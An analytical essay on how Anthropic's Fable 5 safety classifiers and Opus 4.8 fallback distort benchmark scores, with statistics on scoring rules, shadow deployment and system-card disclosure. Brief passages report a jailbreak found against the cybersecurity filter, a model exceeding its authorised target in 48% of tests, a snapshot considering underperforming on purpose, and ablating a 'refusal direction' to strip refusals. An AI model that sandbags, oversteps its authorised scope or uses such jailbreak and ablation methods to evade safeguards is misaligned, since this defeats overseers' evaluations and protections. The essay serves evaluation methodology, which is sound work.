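How much the noise matters also depends on whether the question is about this benchmark or about coding tasks in general. If the filter flagged the same tasks on every attempt, the 93 trials would represent only about 19 tasks. Three or four tasks that Mythos 5 always solves and the fallback system never does would account for the entire loss. The filter would then have a repeatable effect on this benchmark, but a different set of 89 coding tasks might contain no such tasks.

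Another way to judge the noise is to run one model twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a "null test" that compares two samples from the same model to see how much they differ when nothing has changed. In a similar comparison on Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reports that it got 83% for GPT-5.5 with mini-SWE-agent, while Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, got 81% with the same harness and effort setting. That two-point difference makes 3.7 points look less remarkable, although a difference between two laboratories doesn't measure the noise within one of them.

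The filter probably lowered the score, since it replaced the stronger model in a fifth of the trials. There isn't good evidence that the loss exceeded the 1.1 points expected from random flagging. Weaker models in Ganz and colleagues' experiments generally benefited from the work they inherited, so a larger loss would seem better explained by the flagged tasks favouring Mythos 5 than by the handover doing harm.

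### Why answered-only scores are misleading

An answered-only score includes only the main model's answers, but it still depends on the filter, which determines which questions are counted. The answered-only score minus the unfiltered score is f(u − m), so the two are equal only if the main model would be equally accurate on flagged and unflagged items. The answered-only score is too high if the filter removes the hard questions, and too low if it removes a subject the model is especially good at.

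On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1's answered-only score of 41.8% is nearly twice its blended score. This could be because the fallback models are much worse at this work, because the 67 tasks the filter left alone were easier than the 195 it flagged, or both. These scores aren't enough to tell which.

With agents, whether an attempt is flagged can depend on what happens during the task. A long attempt gives the classifier more opportunities to fire, and Ganz and colleagues note that easier tasks tend to finish sooner. So the unflagged attempts may include too many quick successes, even if the classifier doesn't take difficulty into account. The classifier can also flag one attempt at a task and not another, if the model happens to open a suspicious file in only one of them.

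Testers can reduce the problem by scoring every model on the same unflagged tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of long agent tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.8% on the tasks it completed without a switch. That compares with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8, according to The Batch's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. This ranks the models more fairly on those tasks, but it doesn't show how Fable 5 would have done on the others.

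The same results show why testers should publish the counts. The article gives a score of 17.6% for the tasks that switched to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% for all tasks. By the blended formula, a score of 22.0% would require about 15% of tasks to have switched. But the article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35%, which would give a blended score of about 21.0%. The 22.0% and 35% figures may cover different sets of tasks, or one of them may be wrong.

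### How an average can hide a collapse

Most headline scores combine several tests, and averaging dilutes a loss in any one subject. If an index weights ten tests equally and a filter lowers the score on one of them by 40 points, the index falls by only 4 points. If the index doesn't cover the affected subject, it doesn't change.

Counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's Vals Index, Vals AI's combined score, from 67.9% to 66.9%, but more than halved its score on SRE Bench. The contrast was even greater for the original Fable 5, which lost 0.2 points on the Vals Index and nearly 38 points on GPQA Diamond.

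A filter can also affect parts of a single benchmark unevenly. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time in 2026, then brought it back with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. It fell only 2 points on the Integration half of the benchmark, but 19.3 points on the Observability half, which involves finding faults from the records that running systems produce. A company using the model to build software would barely have noticed the new classifier, but the model would have been much worse for diagnosing failures.

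Mercor's comparison also shows that f can change whenever a developer adjusts the classifier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another pair with one underlying model, released in November 2026. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports the company's figure of about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. If the same reduction had applied to the original Terminal-Bench run, the flagged share would have fallen from 20.9% to 9.4%. If the gap on the tasks still flagged had stayed at 17.7 points, the loss would have fallen from 3.7 points to about 1.7. The gap might change, though, because a more precise classifier would probably stop flagging some kinds of tasks before others.

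### When a filter raises the score

Under ordinary scoring, a block can't raise the score, because an unanswered question earns no more than a wrong one. This changes if wrong answers lose points and refusals don't. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a refusal earns 0. The main model's average on the flagged questions is then m − k(1 − m), and blocking them helps if this is negative:

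m < k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses a full point, blocking the flagged questions raises the score whenever the model would get fewer than half of them right. For example, if the model would answer 6 of 20 flagged questions correctly and 14 incorrectly, it would lose a net 8 points on them. A filter that blocked all 20 would raise the total by 8 points without making the model any more accurate. If the deduction is only a quarter of a point, blocking raises the score only if the model would get fewer than 20% of the flagged questions right.

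Fallback can raise even an ordinary score if b is greater than m. A model that is stronger overall may be worse at a particular kind of question, or may refuse questions that the older fallback model answers. If wrong answers lose points, the fallback model could also score better by answering "I don't know" more often.

Tests of whether a system refuses harmful requests measure what the filter is designed to do, so every correct block counts as a success. The same classifier can therefore make a system look safer than its underlying model on one test and less capable on another.

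## How do developers test whether a filter costs capability?

A developer can switch its own filter off and run the same tasks again, which outsiders usually can't do. Comparing the two runs shows how much the filter lowers the benchmark score. The developer needs different tests to find out how often the filter interrupts ordinary users and whether those interruptions were mistakes.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
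|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark with the filter on and off | Points lost on that benchmark | Losses on work unlike the benchmark |
| Shadow deployment | How often the filter would flag real traffic | How users would have reacted to a flag |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Overreaction to alarming words | How often this happens in ordinary use |
| Live A/B test | Changes in what users do | Small effects, and the effect of having no filter at all |
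| Expert review of flagged cases | The share of flags that were mistakes | Harmful content that the filter never flagged |

### The same benchmark, filtered and unfiltered

Besides Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reported four benchmarks on which both configurations did the same tasks under matching conditions. SWE-bench Pro is a harder version of SWE-bench Verified. OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, and Toolathlon consists of 108 tasks in office and business software.

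| Benchmark | Mythos 5 (unfiltered) | Fable 5 (filtered) | Opus 4.8 (fallback) | Points lost to the filter | Points lost if Opus 4.8 did every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 0.3 | 11.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0 | 1.6 |
| Toolathlon | 61.7% | 61.7% | 59.9% | 0 | 1.8 |

The last column shows how sensitive each comparison is. The identical scores on OSWorld-Verified and Toolathlon are very weak evidence about how often the filter fired, because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at these tasks as Mythos 5. If the filter had sent a random fifth of the OSWorld tasks to Opus 4.8, the expected loss would have been only 0.3 points.

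SWE-bench Pro is more informative because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is much weaker there. If the filter flagged tasks at random, a loss of 0.3 points would mean that Opus 4.8 did about 3% of the work, compared with about 7% on SWE-bench Verified. Both estimates are rough because the losses could be due to chance. Anthropic averaged five attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and even if all 2,500 attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points.

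Toolathlon's other measures also point to ordinary variation. Mythos 5 solved 63 tasks on all three attempts and Fable 5 solved 60, but Fable 5 solved more tasks at least once, 74 to Mythos 5's 72. The four comparisons suggest that the filter caused little loss of performance on ordinary software and office work, but none of them tests a subject that the filter was built to restrict.

Anthropic found a drop in scores on LAB-Bench FigQA, which asks questions about figures from biology papers. Mythos 5 scored 88.9% without tools, and Fable 5 scored lower because its biology classifiers flagged the images. Anthropic says Fable 5's vision was no worse.

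### Benchmarks reported for only one configuration

For most benchmarks, Anthropic's system card gives only one of the two scores, or two scores from different tests.

| Reported for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 only | All the cybersecurity, healthcare and life sciences tests; ProgramBench; GPQA Diamond; Humanity's Last Exam; BrowseComp; most of the mathematics and chart-reading tests |
| Fable 5 only | FrontierCode, FrontierSWE, CursorBench, MCP Atlas, AutomationBench, GDPval-AA, Finance Agent, Vending-Bench 2, Blueprint-Bench 2 |
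| Both, under different conditions | OfficeQA Pro, GDP.pdf, Legal Agent Benchmark |

Outside organisations ran many of the tests in the second row, probably on the version they could access. The first row includes the subjects where the filter matters most.

Anthropic gave no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 100% of ProgramBench tasks, so any score would have measured Opus 4.8.

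All seven groups of life sciences tests are for Mythos 5, so the results don't directly describe the public product. The launch filter sent most life sciences requests to Opus 4.8, so that model's scores are a better guide to what a biologist would have received. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 1.1 points on a test of single-cell sequencing analysis, 7.1 on fixing laboratory protocols and 11 on questions about patents. The filter could therefore have made a biologist's answers almost no worse or quite a lot worse, depending on the work.

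Combining scores from different tests can be misleading, as with OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury documents. Anthropic got 67.1% for Mythos 5 using extracted text, while the software company Databricks got 57.9% for Fable 5 using images of the pages. The 9.2-point difference can't be attributed to the filter, because the change of format alone can lower a score by far more. Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% with text and 48.1% with page images. Anthropic also ran its Mythos 5 test with the safeguard classifiers on, even though the name suggests they were off.

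Developers can sometimes tell from a single run whether a filter affected the result. When Andon Labs tested Fable 5 at running a simulated vending machine business, the filter never triggered a fallback, so the result applies to the underlying model as well as the filtered product.

### Why risk assessments switch the filter off

A risk assessment estimates what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter that worked on single questions, though after about two more days the institute still couldn't reliably complete long tasks with it. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Vetted users get some of those abilities legitimately.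 Testing only the filtered version would understate all these risks.

Developers should base claims about a product on tests with the filter on, because an unfiltered score measures abilities that the product may not give customers such as hospitals or security companies.

OpenAI also measures dangerous abilities without safeguards. With production safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The UK AI Security Institute likewise tested a pre-release version of Astra in 2026 with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. Such results show the abilities the filter has to contain, but measuring the filter's effect would require running the same tests with it on.

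Developers don't always make clear whether safeguards were on during a test. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and that Astra did so in 0% of cases, but it doesn't specify there whether Astra's safeguards were on. The improvement could come partly from the filter if they were, but comes from the model if both ran without safeguards.

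### Recording flags without acting on them

In shadow deployment, which Anthropic used for its second-generation Constitutional Classifiers, the developer runs a classifier on real traffic but lets every answer through. This measures how often the classifier flags real requests, and the developer can run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic to see where they disagree. But because no answers are blocked, shadow deployment can't show whether users would have rephrased the question, accepted a weaker answer or given up.

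The same approach works on a benchmark, and it is usually better than two separate runs. Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks and a silent classifier flags 40 of them. The model solves 30 of the flagged tasks and 400 of the other 460. This one run gives an unfiltered score of 86%, a zero-credit score of 80% and an answered-only score of 87%. The developer then runs the fallback model on only the 40 flagged tasks. If it solves 22, the blended score is 84.4%, so the filter has lowered the score by 1.6 points.

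If the developer had run all 500 tasks separately with the filter on and off, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and a loss of 1.6 points would be hard to tell from chance. Because the developer used the same answers for both conditions on the 460 unflagged tasks, those tasks add no noise to the difference. The standard error falls to about 0.8 points, even if the two models' successes on the flagged tasks are unrelated. The developer also needs 540 runs instead of 1,000.

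Long agent tasks are harder to pair because two attempts at the same task soon diverge. A developer could save the state of the task when the filter raises a flag, then have the main model and the fallback model each continue from there. Anthropic used a similar method to study destructive behaviour. It cut off real coding sessions just before a model did something destructive, had several models continue each session for up to eight actions, and compared the results with paired statistical tests. A language model had to simulate the computer's response to most commands. A benchmark that runs in a container could restore the real files instead, making the comparison more realistic.

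### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that a crude filter might reject, such as an XSTest question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Developers can use these sets to check quickly whether a filter is reacting to words instead of meaning. The prompts aren't a sample of real requests, so a filter that flags 3% of OR-Bench won't necessarily flag 3% of ordinary traffic.

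Anthropic has its own set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, in seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the conversation), Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of them and Fable 5 refused 0.01%. The difference is within the margins of error, so it isn't evidence that adding a filter made the system more willing to answer.

This result doesn't show how often the filter flagged prompts, either. Anthropic ran Fable 5 with model switching on, so if the filter flagged a harmless prompt and Opus 4.8 answered it, the test presumably wouldn't count a refusal. To measure the filter, a developer has to count flags as well as refusals.

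Everything else about the two runs should also match. Fable 5 refused 0.49% of the same prompts when Anthropic tested it with a near-final version of the Claude.ai system prompt. Someone who compared this figure with the 0.03% for Mythos 5 might blame the filter for a difference that probably came from the system prompt.

### Live tests and expert review

In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. Switching a weapons filter off for half the public would be reckless, so the developer would more likely compare two filter thresholds, or compare fallback with blocking. The developer should randomize by user rather than by message, because someone who has just been blocked may write the next message differently.

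Anthropic ran A/B tests before releasing Fable 5, but its published results concern the emotional tone of conversations. It analysed 40,000 conversations per model on Claude.ai and another 40,000 per model in Claude Code, its programming tool. About 2.1% of Fable 5's conversations on Claude.ai had a negative tone, overwhelmingly because a task had gone wrong.

A similar test of a filter, with 40,000 conversations in each group, would have a good chance of detecting a rise in the rate of negative conversations from 2.1% to 2.4%. If the filter intervened in 5% of conversations and turned one in ten of those negative, the rate would rise by 0.5 points, which the test should detect. If it turned only one in fifty negative, the rate would rise by 0.1 points, and the test would probably miss it.

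A high flag rate could mean a bad filter or a lot of misuse, so someone has to read the flagged cases. If a shadow deployment flags 50 of 100,000 exchanges and experts judge 30 of them harmless, 60% of the flags are mistakes, but those mistakes would have affected only 0.03% of all exchanges. Quoting either figure alone can mislead. The experts should also read a random sample of unflagged exchanges, because reading only flagged ones can't reveal anything the classifier missed. Preferably, they wouldn't know which exchanges were flagged.

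Reviewers won't always agree, particularly about work that could help either an attacker or a defender. ALICE, one of the firms that tested Fable-like safeguards on Opus 4.8, found that the safeguards handled marginal cases of this kind inconsistently. I expect human reviewers to do the same, so a study should report how often they disagreed.

### The safeguards-on audit

Anthropic also checked how the filtered system behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Its main behavioural audit covers the unfiltered Mythos 5. In about 2,900 sessions, an investigator model invents users, tools and situations to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge model scores the results. At launch, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar because it uses the same underlying model. That inference is fair for the model, but Opus 4.8 writes some of the product's answers.

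Anthropic therefore ran a smaller audit with the safeguards on. It tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each behind the misuse classifiers in use in early June 2026, and left Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 in place. The audit used only the misuse scenarios. It included roughly 440 investigations per model, and the investigator could take at most 50 actions in each. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 served as both investigator and judge.

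Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the conversation transcripts, and overall it appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 or the other recent models. The filter probably accounts for some of this resistance, because in the main audit the unfiltered Mythos 5 was only about as resistant to misuse as Opus 4.8. The smaller audit had no unfiltered run of the same model, so it can't confirm this.

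Anthropic charted the classifiers' block rates per turn, per branch (one version of a conversation, since the investigator can rewind and try again) and per investigation. These rates can differ widely. If a classifier had a 3% chance of firing on each turn, independently of the others, it would fire at least once in 53% of 25-turn conversations.

The fallback rate is almost useless for measuring lost capability, because the investigator was trying to cause harm and Anthropic wanted frequent flags. Measuring how much capability legitimate users lose would require a similar audit with harmless tasks, run with the filter on and off.

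### How many exchanges are enough?

A developer may want to show that a filter flags no more than 0.05% of harmless exchanges. Even if a test produces no flags at all, the true rate could be above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no flags in n independent exchanges is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound, the developer needs enough exchanges to bring this probability down to 5%:

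(1 − 0.0005)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9995) ≈ 5,990

If a filter flags none of about 6,000 exchanges, the 95% upper bound on its flag rate is 0.05%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of exchanges, so a set of 250 harmless prompts with no flags only rules out rates above about 1.2%. To support the 0.05% bound, the developer would need about 9,500 exchanges if one were flagged, or 12,600 if two were.

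The calculation assumes that the exchanges are independent, but exchanges from one conversation usually share a subject. If each conversation contributes ten exchanges and the correlation between their flags is 0.5, the 6,000 exchanges provide only as much information as about 1,100 independent ones. Taking one exchange from each of 6,000 conversations would avoid this problem.

The bound also applies only to traffic like the sample. A filter that never fires on 6,000 programming questions may still fire often on virology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns similarly that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

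Comparing two filters takes even more data if each runs on different traffic. A developer would need about 47,000 exchanges per filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that flags 0.10% of exchanges and one that flags 0.05%. If both filters run on the same exchanges, and the stricter one flags everything the other does plus some more, about 16,000 would be enough, because only the exchanges that just one filter flags affect the comparison.

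### Separating the filter from the model's own refusals

Even a perfectly paired test measures only the filter's effect on a model that has already had safety training. That training may lower a score because the model declines some tasks, or because it has become worse at tasks it still attempts, a loss sometimes called a safety tax. To separate these effects, a developer needs to test a third configuration, a helpful-only version of the model.

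Suppose that all three configurations attempt the same 100 tasks:

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 85 | |
| Finished model, filter off | 80 | −5 from safety training |
| Finished model, filter on | 74 | −6 from the filter |

If the finished model declined three tasks and the helpful-only version solved two of them, refusals account for two of the five points lost in training. The other three points are a loss of ability, or noise. The developer should also check whether the finished model would have refused any of the tasks the filter blocked. Blocking those tasks doesn't lower the score, because the model wouldn't have solved them anyway.

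It is hard to find a helpful-only model that allows a clean comparison. Anthropic used one for some of its biological and chemical risk tests, but it was an earlier snapshot, and Anthropic didn't directly compare its performance with that of the finished Mythos 5. The snapshot also considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of tasks. A difference in performance between an earlier snapshot and a finished model could come from other training in between.

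Researchers without a helpful-only version can try to remove a model's refusals. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tried this on four open reasoning models. They averaged each model's activations on prompts it refused and on prompts it answered, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". They then removed that direction from the activations while the model ran. The models complied with more harmful requests, but their scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms. A model modified this way is therefore a poor baseline, because the damage from the removal could hide a real safety tax in the normal model.

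Refusals also vary from one run to the next. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five reasoning traces for each, and sampled five answers from each trace. Holding the trace fixed substantially reduced the variation in whether a model refused. In one small model, continuations that opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" always led to refusal, while an opening about "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" nearly always led to compliance.

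If a developer generates new reasoning for the filtered run, the model may refuse a task that it attempted in the unfiltered run, and the developer could wrongly blame the filter. Reusing the same reasoning and answers, as in the silent benchmark run, prevents this. The problem is probably smaller on ordinary benchmarks than on prompts chosen to be harmful or borderline.

A refusal can also be partial. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 never fully refused to help with AI safety research but partially refused in 7.2% of cases. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" could miss partial refusals and record them as poor work.

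Failures are easier to interpret when the tasks are easy. To test its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic used tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest a refusal or block rather than a lack of ability. Its automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of the tasks and Fable 5 to complete 5%. A developer could use the same approach with harmless tasks that the unfiltered model almost always solves. Nearly every new failure would then come from the filter or the fallback.

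### What a system card should state

Anthropic's Terminal-Bench entry has much of what a reader needs, but not the results for each task or the success rate on the flagged trials. To make a filtered score interpretable, a system card should state:

- which classifiers were on, their version or date, and the system prompt
- what happened after a flag, including which fallback model took over and for how long
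- how many tasks, trials or exchanges the filter flagged, by subject, and at what point in long tasks
- the unfiltered and filtered scores from the same harness, with the same effort setting and token limits
- whether answers from the fallback model earned credit, and how many of them were correct
- how many times the model itself refused, counted separately from blocks
- the number of tasks and attempts, with the uncertainty of the paired difference
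- the result for each task, or at least for the flagged and unflagged groups
- which benchmarks have no filtered score, and whether the developer ran them or assumed the result

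## What did independent evaluators find when they tested filtered models?

Independent evaluators couldn't switch off Fable 5's filter, so they had to decide how to score a task when Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. They could count Opus 4.8's answer, count the task as a failure, or report the two models' work separately. The choice made little difference to scores on office work but a very large difference on science questions. One evaluator, ARC Prize, declined to run its official tests on Fable 5 at launch, for a reason unrelated to the filter.

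### When fallback answers count

Before Fable 5's release, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested it with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and gave full credit for the fallback's answers. Fable 5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 and 3.5 ahead of Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fallback occurred on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions.

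Fable 5 might have lost its lead if the fallback answers had received no credit. If those answers carried 8% of the index's weight and earned credit at Opus 4.8's overall rate of about 61%, they contributed 4.9 points. Without those points, Fable 5 would have scored about 60, roughly level with GPT-5.5 and behind Opus 4.8. This estimate is crude because the index combines benchmark scores, not individual tasks.

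The result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, is more secure. Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, with fallback on 9% of the questions. If those questions had earned no credit, Fable 5 would still have been ahead unless Opus 4.8 had answered roughly 80% of them correctly. That seems unlikely, since Opus 4.8 got about 46% of the whole exam right.

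Fallback also occurred on 9% of questions in AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge and how often a model makes things up. The hallucination rate published for Fable 5 therefore partly describes Opus 4.8.

The scoring rule hardly matters for office work because fallback is rare. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports fallback on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work that ranks models by Elo rating. Fable 5 was rated 1,932 and Opus 4.8 was rated 1,890. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would be expected to win about 56% of direct comparisons.

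These counts would have missed Fable 5's safeguard against frontier AI development, which was still invisible at launch. The safeguard probably triggered too rarely to affect a general index but could have affected a test of machine-learning engineering.

### What rerouting did to the bill

Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that a full run of the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8. It adds that the filter raised costs further because rerouted requests count towards the bill. But the bill was exactly double, which the difference in token prices would fully explain if both models used the same number of tokens. Humanity's Last Exam cost about $2,174 with fallback, only 10% more than the most expensive run with an earlier Opus model.

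Rerouting could save the tester money, because Anthropic didn't yet charge for requests blocked before any output, leaving only the cheaper model's answer to pay for. If the block came partway through, the tester also paid for the input and for the text Fable 5 had already written.

Suppose an answer takes 20,000 output tokens, which cost $1.00 on Fable 5 and $0.50 on Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 stops and Opus 4.8 has to start again, the total cost is $0.50 if Fable 5 stopped at the beginning, $1.00 if it stopped halfway, and $1.40 if it stopped after 18,000 tokens. Ignoring the input, fallback therefore costs more than an uninterrupted Fable 5 answer only if Fable 5 has already written more than half the answer.

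Anthropic now charges for some early refusals, which makes costs harder to track. When a fallback succeeds, the API doesn't report the category of the original refusal, so a testing program can't determine whether Anthropic charged for it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, leaves these charges out of its estimates, so testers may exceed the spending limits they set in it.

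### GPQA Diamond under two scoring rules

Vals AI also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable 5's API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU as the main benchmarks affected. The last two are broad academic tests, and MMMU includes images.

Vals AI then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this lowered Fable 5's Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank on that test fell from second to 94th. Since the index fell by just 0.22 points when the GPQA score fell by 37.6, GPQA could have had at most about 0.6% of the index's weight, so the index effectively left out the test that the scoring rule affected most.

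The two GPQA scores are enough to estimate how many questions the filter blocked. If Fable 5 was as accurate on the questions it answered as the blended system was overall, the blocked share was:

f = 1 − 55.56 / 93.18 ≈ 40.4%

The filter blocked an estimated 80 of the 198 questions. The assumption behind this estimate could be wrong, but the estimate can't be far off. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for 37.6% of all the questions, so the filter must have blocked at least that share. Fable 5 answered 55.6% of the questions correctly by itself, so the filter can't have blocked more than the other 44.4%.

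Vals AI's launch notes don't give a fallback rate for GPQA, but its task counts for Fable 5.1 on two other benchmarks can be used to test the method.

| Model and benchmark | Blended score | Zero-credit score | Estimated flagged share | Possible range | Vals AI's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.2% | 55.6% | 40.4% | 37.6–44.4% | Not given |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 7.1% | 6.0–21.0% | 8.6% |
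| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% | 12.2–89.3% | 74.4% |

The estimate was too low both times, because Fable 5.1 did better on the tasks the filter did not flag than the fallback models did on the flagged ones. The error was large on SRE Bench. The same bias on GPQA would put the true share somewhat above 40.4%, but the range limits the error to 4 points. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. GPQA includes physics and chemistry as well as biology, so an overall rate of about 40% is plausible.

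Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 85% of the blocked questions correctly. People who used Fable 5 with fallback therefore lost very little accuracy on questions like these, while API users without fallback got no answer to about two in five.

### Separating the two models' work

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks in 55 fields, which its creators developed with over 250 industry experts. They tested Fable 5 in Claude Code, where fallback to Opus 4.8 was automatic. They separated the "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 did alone, from those that Opus 4.8 did partly or entirely.

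| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | | |
| All | 22.0% | 24.0% | |

GPT-5.5 was ahead under either rule, by 1 point on the tasks the filter didn't touch and by 2 points on all tasks. The filter may have lowered Fable 5's score by about a point, but that doesn't explain why Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5. Both leads are small. An archived version of the public leaderboard had 147 tasks, and on a set of that size a point is about one and a half tasks.

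These pass rates imply that about 15% of tasks were diverted, but the reported refusal rate was about 35%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since it could only put the implied share between 13% and 18%.

The benchmark has two leaderboards, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. The "Full" one includes tasks that need commercial software, paid services or licensed data, and the "Unlicensed" one leaves them out. One possible explanation is that the 35% comes from one leaderboard and the pass rates from the other. The 35% could also count every task in which a classifier fired, even if Opus 4.8 contributed nothing that the evaluators scored.

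*Claude's Benchmark Problems* doesn't give the number of tasks in each group, which would show what share was diverted. That share affects any score that gives diverted tasks zero credit. If 15% of tasks were diverted, Fable 5 would score about 19.3%, above the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 scored on the untouched tasks. If 35% were diverted, Fable 5 would score 14.8%, below Opus 4.8.

OpenAI later used the same benchmark to promote GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported a score of 53.6 for Sol, 13.1 points ahead of Fable 5, which implies 40.5 for Fable 5. That is far above 22.0%, so OpenAI was probably using the benchmark's other measure, an average that includes partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists both measures for a later version of the test, on which Sol has a pass rate of 30.3% and a score of 48.4%. OpenAI specified Fable 5's reasoning setting but not its fallback, so a reader of the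 comparison wouldn't know that Opus 4.8 might have done some of the work behind Fable 5's score.

### Private questions and data retention

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI abstract reasoning puzzles. It keeps some puzzles private so developers can't train on them, but testing a commercial model means sending those puzzles to the developer's servers. ARC Prize therefore requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to retain the data. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests. ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

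The data retention problem was separate from the classifiers, so fixing one wouldn't have fixed the other. ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles seem unlikely to trigger a filter for biology or hacking, so the benchmark might have given outsiders one of their cleanest measurements of the underlying model.

ARC Prize tested Opus 5 even though, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the model's cybersecurity exchanges can still fall back to Opus 4.8, so the classifiers clearly weren't the obstacle to testing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at maximum effort, and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort. Given ARC Prize's policy, Anthropic presumably agreed to zero data retention for the tests.

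Fable 5 has probably been tested on some version of ARC-AGI-3 since then, because a headline in The Decoder ranked Opus 5 above it on that benchmark. ARC Prize also publishes puzzles that anyone can use, so Anthropic may not have changed its retention terms. At least one evaluator with private questions did test Fable 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it was statistically tied with Opus 5.

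Anthropic later offered eligible customers zero data retention with Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The offer is temporary and covers a customer's "own internal business applications", so an outside evaluator might still need a separate agreement. The real-time classifiers continue to apply.

### Repeating a test after the filter changed

A filtered model's score can quickly go out of date, as Mercor found when it reran APEX-SWE on Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gave the original score as 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, and the later score was 54.8%. If the original range is a 95% interval and the later score has a similar one, the drop is about 2.4 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance than the 3.7 points Fable 5 lost on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 stayed in first place, but its lead over Opus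 4.8 fell from 20 points to 9.5.

The size of the drop gives a rough estimate of how many tasks Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5. In June, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 26 points on the Observability tasks, which involve diagnosing faults in running systems. Its score then fell by 19.3 points. If the new classifier flagged tasks at random and Opus 4.8 performed at its usual level, Opus must have taken over about 74% of them. The same calculation for the Integration tasks gives about 14%. Vals AI's count for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, a test of similar work, was 74.4%. The near-exact match with the Observability estimate is luck, but both figures suggest that these filters often flag this kind of work.

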